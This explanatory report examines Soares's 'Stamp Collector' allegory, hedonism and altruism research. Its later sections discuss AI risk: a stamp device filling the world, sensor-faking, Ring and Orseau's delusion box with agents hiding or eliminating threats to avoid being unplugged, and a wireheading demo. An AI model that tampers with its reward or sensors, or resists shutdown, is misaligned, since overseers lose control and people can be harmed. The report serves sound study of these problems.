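# "The Stamp Collector": Nate Soares's thought experiment about what agents want

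## The story of the robot and how it chooses

"The Stamp Collector" is a short allegory about a robot that gathers stamps and a group of philosophers who misunderstand it. Nate Soares published it in April 2015 on Minding Our Way, a blog where he often writes about personal growth. Soares is a former Google engineer who later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He became its executive director a few weeks after the post appeared and is now its president. According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, he is the main author of most of its technical agenda on the theory of agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions by some rule, whether a person, a robot or a program.

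The post belongs to *Replacing Guilt*, a series meant to help people motivate themselves with something healthier than guilt. Soares posts on the discussion site LessWrong as So8res, and the collection of the series there (So8res, 2022) lists the post second in the part called "Fighting for something". The essay before it, *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015), describes his intended readers as people who feel a vague, listless guilt and also believe that altruism does not exist and that humans only ever do what they want. Soares came up with the allegory while talking to a friend of this kind, who cared about other people's freedom and insisted that he did so only for the pleasant feeling it gave him.

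A bibliography entry dates Soares's *The Stamp Collector* to 26 April 2015. In his previous essay, dated 19 April on LessWrong, Soares promised the allegory for the next day, so he may have run late. This report uses 26 April because the bibliography is more direct evidence. When he reposted the piece on LessWrong, he added a note calling it an allegory to remind people that "they are allowed to care about the outer world".

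### The robot and the philosophers

Some naïve philosophers find a robot that collects trinkets. Whenever they offer it a choice, it takes the option that leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice, bottle caps, aluminium cans, sticks and twigs, unless it expects to trade them for stamps in the next turn or two. So the philosophers call it the stamp collector.

Then they discover computers and work out that the robot is a program running on a processor inside its head. The program is too complicated for them to follow, but they can tell that it has only a few sensors, on its eyes and inside its inventory. They can also see that it uses these sensors to build a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what each action would lead to.

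This worries one of the philosophers, who doesn't see how the robot could be collecting stamps when the stamps are outside its head and the program has access only to its own reconstruction of them. A second philosopher answers that the robot's memory must contain a stamp counter, a place that holds the number of stamps it has. Since that number is inside the robot's head, the philosopher reasons, it must be what the robot is maximising. The others agree, and they all stop wondering how the robot works.

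The first philosopher is right that the robot acts only on its model. If a faulty sensor added a nonexistent stamp to the model, the robot would reach for it. But it doesn't follow that the robot can't be trying to collect real stamps.

### Two errors

Soares calls the first mistake the homunculus error. A homunculus is an imagined little person who sits inside a head, looks out through the eyes and works the controls. Such a person could reach the robot's memory directly but would see the outside world only on a screen. The philosophers unknowingly picture the program this way, so they suppose that it has "true access" to its stamp counter and only second-hand access to its inventory.

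But the counter and the inventory are both hardware. When the program reads the counter, a signal travels from a memory chip to the processor, and the chip can fail or somebody can overwrite it. When the program checks its inventory, a signal travels from a sensor to the processor, and that can go wrong too. The second route is longer and probably noisier, but it is the same sort of route. Soares writes that there is no "magic circle containing the memory but not the inventory".

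The philosophers' argument assumes that a program can aim only at things it has true access to. If the robot has true access to nothing, including its counter, then this premise implies that it can't aim at anything. Yet the robot reliably ends up with stamps, so the premise must be false. Soares replaces it with a much weaker condition, that the robot's model must correlate with the world. A program that picks the actions it predicts will bring in stamps will tend to accumulate them if its predictions are roughly right.

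The second error is to explain a choice by another choice. The philosophers wanted to know how a machine can pick outcomes with more stamps, and they answered that it picks outcomes where the counter is higher, which doesn't explain how it picks anything. Similarly, saying that a wall is red because it consists of tiny red atoms doesn't explain redness. Soares compares this kind of explanation to élan vital, the special life force that people once used to explain why living flesh obeys the mind and dead flesh does not.

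Some LessWrong readers thought this too harsh. One argued that élan vital does carry a little information, because it places the change in the flesh itself, whereas when an object changes colour at sunset, only the light has changed. This reader thought the mistake was treating the label as a complete answer. Another pointed out that explaining things in terms of other things has to stop somewhere, since eventually one has to ask what matter is made of.

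The first of these readers has a point that also applies to the philosophers. "It maximises the stamp counter" is a poor account of how the robot works, but you can use it to predict what the robot will do if you offer to change the counter. Soares agrees that the idea becomes a proper explanation once somebody spells out the program behind it, and then he tests it. Explaining choice by choice is therefore a mistake only if the explanation stops there. The philosophers' argument fails because of the homunculus error.

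### Two rules that differ in one place

Soares gives a proper explanation of how the robot chooses, in steps. The program uses data from the sensors to build its world model, which includes a representation of how many stamps are in the inventory. For each available action, it uses the model to predict how many stamps the inventory would hold afterwards. Then it outputs the action with the highest prediction. None of these steps involves wanting anything, and the closest thing to a choice is finding the largest of several numbers, which any programmer can code in a line or two.

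Call this the world rule: choose the action predicted to lead to the most real stamps. The philosophers' idea, spelled out to the same standard, is the counter rule: choose the action predicted to lead to the highest number in the stamp counter. Let $S$ be the number of stamps in the inventory after the action, $C$ the number in the stamp counter after the action, and $E[\,\cdot \mid a]$ the value that the world model predicts, on average, if the robot takes action $a$. Then:

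$$\text{World rule:}\quad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; E[S \mid a]$$

$$\text{Counter rule:}\quad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; E[C \mid a]$$

The notation $\arg\max_a$ means "the action for which the following quantity is largest". (Soares speaks simply of predicted stamps. The averages only cover the case where the robot is unsure what will happen.)

Both programs run entirely inside the robot's head and consult a model, and neither has direct access to the outcome it is about. They differ in one letter, which stands for something the model describes. The model can describe an inventory just as it can describe a memory chip. If the philosophers say the first program is impossible because stamps are not in the head, they have to explain why the second is possible, since the counter's future state is not in the head either and the robot has to predict it.

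In ordinary life the two rules lead to the same actions, because each new stamp raises the counter by one. Watching the robot choose stamps over bottle caps therefore can't show which rule it follows. To find out, we need a case where getting more stamps and raising the counter require different actions.

In the story's counter test, an experimenter who has found a way to increase the stamp counter offers the robot a choice. Under option A, the robot gets one stamp, which raises the counter by 1 in the normal way. Under option B, it gets no stamp, and the experimenter raises the counter by 10.

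| | Real stamps gained (world rule) | Increase in counter (counter rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: one stamp | 1 | 1 |
| Option B: no stamp, counter altered | 0 | 10 |

A robot that follows the world rule compares 1 with 0 and takes the stamp, while one that follows the counter rule compares 1 with 10 and takes the alteration. One of the philosophers immediately says that the robot in the story will of course choose the alteration, but it takes the stamp.

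The test works only if the robot understands the offer and believes it, a condition the story doesn't mention. A counter-rule robot whose world model doesn't include people who can write to its memory would expect the counter to go up by 1 under option A and by nothing under option B, so it would take the stamp too, out of ignorance. A further offer could help to distinguish these cases. The robot would get no stamps either way, but could accept or refuse a change to its counter. An ignorant robot has no reason to prefer either choice. Among robots that understand the offer, a counter-rule robot accepts, while a world-rule robot that relies on the counter to plan later trades should refuse, because a false count will leave it with fewer stamps later on.

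### Is the counter rule more complicated?

Before he runs the test, Soares gives a reason to doubt the counter rule. He agrees that you could build a machine that follows this rule, but he calls the hypothesis "strictly more complicated", which counts against it from the start, given the usual preference for simpler explanations. As he describes it, the counter-rule program does everything the other program does, and then also predicts how the outcome would affect a particular place in memory.

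That is right if the program predicts the counter by first predicting stamps, but it doesn't have to work that way. The two formulas above are the same length, so any difference in complexity has to come from specifying $S$ and $C$ inside the model. A place in memory is fairly easy to specify, at least for a program whose model covers its own hardware. "Stamp" is harder to specify because it's unclear whether a forgery, half a stamp, or a stamp that has been through the wash should count. A program could also learn from experience which actions tend to push the counter up without ever having a concept of stamps, and that program might well be shorter.

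On the other hand, a robot with no model of its own insides would need much extra machinery to follow the counter rule. So which hypothesis is simpler depends on the robot, and "strictly" is too strong. This weakens the allegory only slightly, because a complexity penalty only sets the odds before the evidence comes in, and the two rules make opposite predictions about the counter test if the robot understands the offer.

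### Stampyness

After the robot takes the stamp, the philosophers still defend their view. They conclude that refusing to have the counter tampered with must have a "stampyness" worth more than ten stamps. By stampyness they mean the robot's internal measure of how much an action would increase its stamp counter.

The experimenter then raises the offer, so the robot must choose between one stamp and increasing the counter by Ackermann(g64, g64), a number far too large to write out. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers are impressed. They conclude that the stampyness of refusing depends on how much one refuses, and that the robot must be very happy to have had such a compelling offer to turn down. Finally, the experimenter offers to set the counter to its maximum, and the robot takes the stamp before the experimenter finishes the sentence. No increase in the counter can beat the maximum,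 so the philosophers invent another counter for "micro-stampyness", which the robot receives at the very moment it selects an action, before anybody can interfere.

The absurdly large offers rule out the possibility that the robot mostly wants stamps but also wants a higher counter a bit. Suppose it cared about both, with weight $w$ on real stamps and $1-w$ on the counter. Option A would then score $w + (1-w) = 1$, and an option B that adds $N$ to the counter would score $(1-w)N$. If the robot refuses $N = 10$, the counter could still have a weight of almost a tenth, but if it refuses Ackermann(g64, g64), any weight on the counter is too small to matter.

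Micro-stampyness escapes all of this because it can be made to fit whatever the robot does, and that is its flaw. The only evidence for how much micro-stampyness an action has is that the robot took it. If the robot had gone for the altered counter, the philosophers would have said that altering it had more. They can always give 1 to the action the robot took and 0 to the others, but they can't predict the choice beforehand. The fairest way to score them is to assume they give each option a probability of one half. Over three offers, that gives what happened a probability of one in eight, while under the world rule it was nearly certain. Anyone who updates on evidence in the ordinary way should therefore multiply the odds in favour of the world rule by about eight, and double them again with every further refusal.

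The philosophers could fix this by saying where the second counter is and letting somebody read it in advance. But then somebody could also offer to alter it, which would repeat the counter test on a different chip.

Micro-stampyness probably has some appeal because it resembles a more plausible idea. A world-rule program computes the predicted number of stamps for each action, stores that number in memory, and outputs the action with the highest one. In a sense, then, the robot does maximise something in its head. But the number is a forecast about the inventory, and the robot doesn't act in order to make its forecasts high. If someone offered to rewrite its forecasting code so that every future action appeared to yield a million stamps, the robot would evaluate the offer with its current code. That code would predict no extra stamps, and probably a lot of bad decisions afterwards, so the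 robot would decline.

Soares thinks the philosophers have mistakenly started to treat actions as ends. They picture a robot that steers towards whichever action it likes best, but actions, he writes, "do not themselves have intrinsic worth". Saying that an agent ranks its actions by how good they are doesn't explain what makes an action good. Soares's robot ranks an action higher if it leads to more stamps.

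### What about dancing?

One LessWrong commenter objected to that last claim, giving the example of dancing, where the main thing achieved is the dancing itself. The commenter suggested that an agent may care about some features of its actions for their own sake, whatever their consequences, and thought it easy to imagine behaviour that this would explain most elegantly.

Another commenter replied that this draws the line between action and outcome in the wrong place. The action is a particular sequence of muscle contractions, and the outcome the dancer is trying to achieve is a beautiful pattern of motion, with a certain rhythm and elegance, and typically also for somebody to perceive it.

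The reply works for a dancer who wants the pattern, but it is less convincing as an answer to every case. Anything you might value about an action can be included in the description of the outcome, even "a world in which I did this". Then "actions are rated by what they achieve" fits every possible agent, and Soares's claim would have the defect he finds in micro-stampyness. To avoid this, you have to say which outcome the dancer wants and then look for a case where she gets that outcome without performing the action. The reply is correct about her if she would be just as content for a machine to move her limbs through the same beautiful pattern. Otherwise, she values doing the dance, and the objection stands.

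Soares can accept this without much harm to his argument against the philosophers, which relies only on the robot example. The sentence about intrinsic worth is either too strong or trivial as a claim about all agents, but it holds for the robot, which would presumably let the stamps arrive by post.

### A result that Soares wrote himself

Nobody ran the counter test, and the robot takes the stamp because Soares wrote that it did. He could have written the opposite, and the story would still have been coherent, but it would have been about a different robot. He concedes this when he says that you could build a counter-maximiser.

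The philosophers claim that a program cannot aim at anything outside itself. One coherent example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and the world rule, written out step by step, is such an example. It gives no evidence about which rule a particular agent follows. To find that out, you would need to run the test or read the program.

A real robot could keep taking the stamp without predicting the effects of its choices. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, another short piece about misreading a machine, describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around, and fires a laser whenever the blue in the image passes a certain threshold. Its procedure contains no forecast of a world with fewer blue objects, though anyone watching would conclude that it is out to destroy them. A stamp robot of the same type could grab any small rectangle with perforated edges. It too would take option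 A every time, however large the number in option B, because it responds only to the stamp's shape. The counter test can therefore rule out the counter rule without establishing the world rule. Better evidence that Soares's robot looks ahead comes at the start of the story, where it picks up dice and bottle caps only when it expects to trade them for stamps.

Writing the world rule down is also easier than building it. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, less than two months after the post, Soares said that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to program a machine to reliably and intelligently pursue a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible. A LessWrong commenter had much the same complaint about the allegory. The commenter thought it was quite correct as psychology, but that for AI it glossed over a problem: nobody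 had yet designed algorithms that tie a machine's goals to the world itself and not just to its model of the world.

Neither remark undermines the toy case. With a handful of trinkets and an accurate inventory sensor, a student could write a world-rule program in an afternoon. The problems arise with agents that are clever enough to fool their own sensors, or that got their rule from training rather than from a programmer. They also arise with the humans in the second half of Soares's post, whose rule nobody wrote down.

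## What the story says about human motives

In the second half of the post, the naïve philosophers come across a group of humans. For the first few weeks, everything the humans do seems to bring them pleasure: they eat good food, have sex, and earn money to spend on pleasurable things later. Then one of them gives a lot of money to charity. The philosophers decide after a few minutes that the pleasure of giving must have outweighed the pleasure of spending. Next, a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. The philosophers are stunned, until one begins to explain that the "micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump must have outweighed something else. Soares cuts the explanation off mid-sentence.

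The philosophers believe in psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. Their first defense of the theory, that people give because it feels good, is better than their second. People often do feel good after giving, so somebody could check whether that is why they give. The second defense repeats the micro-stampyness argument from the robot story and has the same flaw. The philosophers overlook the avoidance of pain, which is the more useful half of their theory. A hedonist could use it to argue that the mother may have foreseen years of grief if she stood still, and that dying in the road may have seemed less painful. That is a definite claim, though probably false of most mothers, who have no time to foresee anything.

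### Listless guilt

Soares attacks this view partly because he thinks it feeds listless guilt, his term for the vague feeling after twelve hours of video games that you should be doing something else. In his account, people half-convince themselves that nothing matters and everyone is selfish, so they don't look for anything to work towards, while the other half of them "goes on yearning for something more".

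In the sequel, *You're allowed to fight for something*, Soares tells readers to look for something in the world that they find unacceptable, so that they feel guilty about not working on that instead of about nothing in particular. He admits that specific guilt can hurt more, but he finds it easier to replace with healthier motivation afterwards. He suggests that readers who already have strong specific guilt consider skipping the post.

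Soares also argues that true selfishness doesn't lead to listless guilt, so if you think you must be selfish but still feel vaguely guilty, perhaps you care about something outside your head. The guilt is weak evidence of this, because a person might feel the same unease out of boredom or because their parents disapproved of idleness. Hedonism could also be true even if believing in it makes people miserable.

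### If "want" covers everything

Many people tell Soares that humans only ever do what they want. He replies that if "want" means whatever people do, he needs new words to distinguish stargazing for fun from giving to charity, which feel very different to him.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, made almost the same complaint in 1726. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he considers people who call every desire self-love because it belongs to the person who has it and satisfying it pleases that person. In that case, he writes, "we should want words to express the difference" between coolly calculating one's own advantage and ruining oneself for the sake of friendship or revenge. Revenge is a good example because a man who ruins himself to harm an enemy is acting neither out of kindness nor in his own interest.

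In *Psychological Egoism*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) identifies the mistake. It is a truism that all my motives are mine, but this doesn't show what they aim at, which is what determines whether an act is selfish.

This defeats only a crude version of hedonism. A careful hedonist can accept as many different words as Soares wants to use and still claim that stargazing and charity serve the same end. Philosophers explain this claim by distinguishing two kinds of desire. An instrumental desire is for something you expect to lead to something else you want, such as a bus ticket to get to town. An ultimate desire is for something you want for its own sake. Hedonists agree that people want others to be happy, but they think such desires are always instrumental to pleasure or relief from pain.

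### Butler's stone

Butler also had an argument against the careful version. You enjoy eating food but wouldn't enjoy swallowing a stone, because you have an appetite for food and not for stones. So the pleasure of getting a thing depends on a desire for that thing, and the desire is distinct from the pleasure.

Feinberg illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were about to drown. He got out, rescued the piglets, and said he had done it only for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that if Lincoln didn't care about the pigs, it is hard to see how rescuing them could have given him peace of mind. Feinberg also borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is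 not the purpose of the voyage.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson think Butler's argument fails. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, they point out that it establishes only this chain of causes:

desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of it and add a link at the front:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

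Butler has shown that people desire food, but not that they desire it ultimately. Lincoln's concern for the pigs could also be instrumental, if their squealing distressed him and he wanted it to stop. The longer chain also avoids the endless regress that Feinberg says follows from a desire for nothing but satisfaction (satisfaction of what? of the desire for satisfaction, and so on). The hedonist's satisfaction is a feeling, and people get it through desires for ordinary things like food. So Sober and Wilson are right that Butler doesn't refute hedonism. But the liner example still shows that pleasure can regularly follow success without having been the aim.

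Butler writes that particular affections "rest in the external things themselves", but he doesn't explain how a feeling inside a person can be about something outside them. Soares adds a mechanism, the same one he gave the robot. A mother's brain can predict what will happen if she jumps and if she doesn't, and rank the predictions by whether the child is alive in them. A hedonistic brain would have to predict its future pleasure in the same way, so the fact that we only see the world through our own minds doesn't support hedonism. The mechanism works equally well for either aim, though, so we still have to find out which one people have.

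### A dollar for the dog

Soares tests this with a thought experiment that works like the counter test. In it, you have fled a regime called the Unethical Psychologist Authoritarians and live in the woods with only a twelve-year-old dog that you raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers you a dollar to let them take the dog out back and shoot it, erase your memory of the conversation, and alter your perceptions so that you experience exactly what you would have if the dog had lived. Visitors will see the dog too, so you won't seem crazy.

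Someone who cares only about their own future experiences should accept, because everything will seem the same to them and they will be a dollar richer. Soares says most people refuse, though he gives no figures.

The best-known ancestor of this case is the experience machine in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would stimulate your brain so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought we would have reasons not to plug in for life, since we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would only make us feel that we had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made a similar point in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). When a futurist told him that pills would one day provide more of the joy of scientific discovery than science does, Yudkowsky answered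 that he would make sure never to take them, because he wanted the discovery as well as the joy.

In both of these cases, the person who refuses is protecting something in their own life. Even someone wholly self-centred could refuse, if they cared about their own achievements as well as their feelings. Soares's version is better for his purpose because the dog stands to lose most. It also gives you less reason to refuse out of attachment to the familiar, because your life would seem to go on as before after the dog deal, whereas plugging into Nozick's machine means leaving the life you know.

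Still, a hedonist has a good reply. The psychologist can control all your later experiences, but not what you feel while deciding. At that moment you know what will happen to the dog if you say yes. The thought is horrible, saying no makes it stop, and a dollar doesn't make up for the distress of saying yes. This distress differs from micro-pleasure because people can report it before they choose, and an experimenter can look for physical signs of it.

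But the distress could play either of two roles. It may cause you to refuse, in which case it could be part of how your brain cares about the dog. If hedonism is right, though, you refuse *in order to* get rid of the distress, and any other way of getting rid of it should work as well. Suppose the psychologist also offers an injection that would calm you at once, before the shooting. If you only want relief, you should take the injection and the dollar. A hedonist who expects you to refuse even then has to say that agreeing to the injection would hurt for an instant longer than refusing it, which does start to sound like micro-pleasure.

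### Batson's experiment

The social psychologist Daniel Batson tested a milder version of this idea in the laboratory. People who help a suffering stranger only to end their own discomfort should help less when they can easily leave, but leaving won't satisfy people who want the stranger to be better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes in detail an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981. Students watched a recording of an actor, called Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. The students believed they were seeing her live. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place.

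To vary how much empathy the students felt, the experimenters gave them a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like or very unlike their own. To vary how easy it was to escape, they told some students that they could go if they declined, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. There were 44 students, eleven in each group. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

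| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

The students with low empathy behaved much as the hedonist predicts. Only two of eleven volunteered when they could walk out, compared with seven when they would have had to go on watching. Among students with high empathy, ten of eleven volunteered when they could leave and nine of eleven when they couldn't, a difference too small to matter. Other experiments by Batson's group gave the same pattern, with one exception. When the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt a lot of empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson's group had expected this, since you can want to help someone and want even more to avoid severe pain.

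The main dispute is whether leaving ends the distress. Students who felt for Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her at home. If so, taking the shocks was their only way to get relief, and hedonism predicts the same high rate of helping as altruism. This objection is serious because most of us would expect to keep thinking about a suffering friend we had walked away from. Stocks and colleagues tested it in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could forget the victim, which is about as close as a laboratory can get to Soares's memory-erasing psychologist. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget fairly easily.

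Groups of eleven are small, but in 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues again found a link between empathy and helping, this time among 680 people online. That makes the link more secure but doesn't show why people help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have hardly begun to test whether people in such experiments help because they want to follow a moral principle or a social norm. If they do, their motive isn't strictly altruistic, but hedonism is still false.

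### Evolution and signalling

One LessWrong reader agreed with Soares that altruism exists but thought evolution explained it better. The reader argued that evolution maximises the spread of genes, so humans are still best modelled as maximisers of an internal counter. Giving to charity signals that you have money to spare, and people give more when others are watching, which altruism alone can't explain.

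But the spread of your genes is a fact about the outside world, not an internal counter, so anyone who really aimed at it would care about the outside world in Soares's sense. Hardly anybody aims at it. The desire for water may exist only because it helped our ancestors reproduce, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but it is still a desire for water. Similarly, natural selection may explain why the mother loves her child, but what she wants is for the child to live.

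Sober and Wilson go further, arguing that evolution probably gave parents ultimate desires of this kind. A purely hedonistic parent looks after a child only while believing that this will bring more pleasure than the alternatives, and a mistaken belief could be fatal to the child. The care of a parent who simply wants the child to be well doesn't depend on that belief. Other philosophers dispute this argument, and a hedonist could reply that a crying baby very reliably causes its parents pain.

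Signalling, too, can be either a cause of generosity or its aim. Perhaps generosity spread among our ancestors because it impressed others, in which case donors today may know nothing about it. Or perhaps donors give in order to impress. Only the second possibility would count against Soares. People give more when watched, which suggests that many of them like to look good but doesn't show that they want nothing else.

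Batson's group also tested this in a 1986 study whose first author was Jim Fultz. Students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and could then offer to spend time with her. In one condition, the experimenters assured them that nobody else would read the notes and that Janet would never find out about a refusal. Students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those asked to read objectively, whether or not anyone would know if they refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't rule out that religious students feared God's disapproval, since they may have believed God would know.

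Another LessWrong reader had always assumed that Christianity was the only reason they cared about others, and was confused to find that they still cared after losing their faith. They were fairly sure they would be happier if they halved their donations and spent the other half visiting close friends in Guatemala, but they didn't want to. A hedonist might suspect that hidden guilt was motivating them, and people do often misjudge their own motives. The reader eventually attributed their concern for others to natural selection, and concluded that goodness can be an end in itself.

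## The stamp collector in explanations of AI risk

People who write about AI risk also tell a story about a stamp collector, but theirs is a different machine from Soares's, and it destroys the world. Computer scientist Nick Hay described it in "The Stamp Collecting Device", which Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes at length. A stamp collector who is also an AI enthusiast builds a device and connects it to the internet for a year. The device has a model of the universe that predicts the effects of any packets (small chunks of data) it sends over the internet. For every possible sequence of packets, it predicts the outcome and counts the stamps collected, then sends the sequence with the highest count.

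In Hay's version, the owner turns the device on and "the world stops, filled with stamps". Hay imagines readers objecting that it seems stupid to infect the internet for the sake of stamps, and that the device would surely realise its owner never meant this, or be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He replies that we have the complete design, and it contains no step in which the device asks itself questions.

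Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, told a deadly version on the YouTube channel Computerphile. An episode listing, TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), dates the eight-minute video to 17 June 2015, about seven weeks after Soares's post. Like Hay's machine, Miles's compares sequences of output by how many stamps it predicts they will produce, so Miles probably got the design from Hay. He may also have borrowed from Soares, but their plots share little except the stamps. Miles was still known for the example in February 2017, when he moved on from his "Killer Stamp Collector" to something more concrete, according to TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020). His team later gave the name Stampy to the character that answers questions on its AI safety site.

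### The same rule with more power

Soares's robot does no harm, but it follows the world rule, as Hay's device does. The robot chooses among trinkets and plans a turn or two ahead, while the device chooses among everything it could send over the internet in a year. With the device's model and internet connection, the robot would fill the world with stamps too.

Hay's design also illustrates what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One part of the device makes predictions and another sets its goal, so you could make it count vaccinated children instead of stamps without changing the model or making its predictions worse. Anyone who thinks a clever enough machine would see stamps as pointless needs to identify the step in the program that would make that judgment.

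Nobody could build this device, though. A single internet packet can carry about 1,500 bytes, so there are roughly $10^{3600}$ different full packets, and the device has to consider every sequence of them. The example shows that a very intelligent agent could in principle have a silly goal. It is little evidence about machines that people can build, whose goals and knowledge may not be separate.

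Telling the device to stop at 170,000 stamps wouldn't remove the problem. As Miles has explained elsewhere, a machine with a cap still has a reason to make reaching the cap more certain. An order from a reliable dealer might give it a 99% chance. A second order would raise that chance, as would guarding the album, and the program has no rule that 99.99% is enough.

A LessWrong commenter accepted this but thought a capped machine would still be somewhat less dangerous, because it would have less reason to gamble. Suppose an attempt to take over the world has a 1% chance of producing a trillion stamps and otherwise produces none. Without a cap, the attempt is worth ten billion stamps on average, far more than the 170,000 the machine could get for certain by placing the order. With the cap, the attempt is worth only 1,700, so the machine would place the order instead. The commenter is right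 about attempts that are unlikely to succeed, but the cap offers much less protection if the machine is nearly sure it would succeed.

Hay and Miles assume that a program can aim at stamps, and their stories of disaster depend on this assumption. Soares argues for it, using a harmless robot as his example. If the philosophers in his story were right, Hay's device could aim only at a number in its own memory, and it would have no further use for stamps once it found another way to raise that number.

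### Why not fake the stamps?

A newcomer to LessWrong raised almost the same doubt in a thread where someone had linked Miles's video. An AI that wants a lot of stamps or paperclips could build factories, convert all kinds of matter into them, and fight off the humans who tried to stop it. Or it could feed false data to its own sensors, which seems far easier. The newcomer couldn't see why the AI would ever build the factories before trying to fool its sensors.

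This suggests a third rule for the robot, the sensor rule: choose the action predicted to make the sensors report the most stamps. If $O$ is the number that the sensors report after the action, then:

$$\text{Sensor rule:}\quad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; E[O \mid a]$$

The experimenter can separate it from the world rule by adding an option C to the counter test, in which the robot gets no stamps but the experimenter rigs its sensors to report 1,000. The table gives each option's score under each rule, assuming that the stamp counter copies whatever the sensors report unless somebody alters the counter directly.

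| | World rule | Counter rule | Sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: one stamp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B: no stamp, counter raised by 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Option C: no stamp, sensors report 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A robot that follows the sensor rule takes option C, and one that follows the world rule still takes the single stamp.

The thread's answer was much the same. One reply said that an AI whose goal is about its sensors will seize them and feed itself favorable readings forever, but an AI whose goal is about the world won't be satisfied with this, because it will know that the world hasn't changed. Another pointed out that the program in Miles's video predicts how many stamps each possible output would bring in. One possible output is a virus that sets every number in every computer to its maximum, but the program doesn't choose it because it predicts that the virus would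 bring in no stamps.

The newcomer then asked how to give an AI a goal about the world when everything it learns arrives as electrical signals. The person answering said they did not know how, but explained that an AI that faked its data would remember doing so, and its model would stay accurate. The newcomer thanked them but still doubted that it could work in practice, and the other person replied that "there is no other way it could work".

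There is another way, since the sensor rule is a valid program. The newcomer had treated two questions as one. Soares answers the first, which is whether an AI that receives only signals must aim at signals. The second is how to build an AI that aims at something else, and the newcomer was right to find the thread's answers to it unsatisfying.

### The delusion box

In 2011, four years before Soares's post, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave a formal version of option C. The paper starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and places a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program for the box, which can replace the agent's observations with any others.

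They considered four agents. The first is a reinforcement learner, which tries to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to show it a 1 every time. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect reward if there is no box. So the agent will use the box by the time that

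$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns half the maximum reward honestly will do so once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

The second agent seeks a goal, which sounds more like Soares's robot, but it judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone, so in effect it follows the sensor rule. Ring and Orseau halve the value of success with every step of delay, which strongly favors faking the observation when that is quicker than reaching the goal. If the agent needs eleven steps to reach the goal and only one to fake the right observation, it will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

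The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only the fourth agent, which wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from data it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the first three agents are interested "only in some inner value", which sounds like what Soares's philosophers say. But that is because they defined those agents' goals in terms of observations. They didn't include an agent that cares how many stamps there are.

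Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt the newcomer's apparent assumption that an AI which fakes its data would at least leave everyone else alone. They also studied agents whose code the environment can change, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because a change to its code would end its perfect reward. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, and they suggest that it could get one by hiding, negotiating, or eliminating threats. These arguments are not full proofs, but an agent that wants to see a 1 forever does have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

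### An agent that takes the bait

You can watch a program make this choice. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis, presents small versions of AIXI-like agents that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, a reward-maximising agent searches a maze of square tiles for a reward dispenser. One blue tile lets it modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the software can handle, about $10^{16}$.

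At first the agent searches for the dispenser normally. It plans six steps ahead, and when the blue tile comes within that range, it abandons the search and heads for the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action brings the same enormous reward. AI researchers call this wireheading, which means raising one's own reward or pleasure signal directly, without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s on rats with electrodes in their brains, which kept pressing a lever to stimulate themselves instead of eating.

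Aslanides built the tile to attract the agent, so the demonstration doesn't show how often agents would find such a shortcut by themselves. As in Soares's story, the outcome follows from a rule that somebody wrote. But the demonstration does show that the philosophers' prediction is correct for some machines, since they would have been right to expect this agent to choose the altered signal over the stamp.

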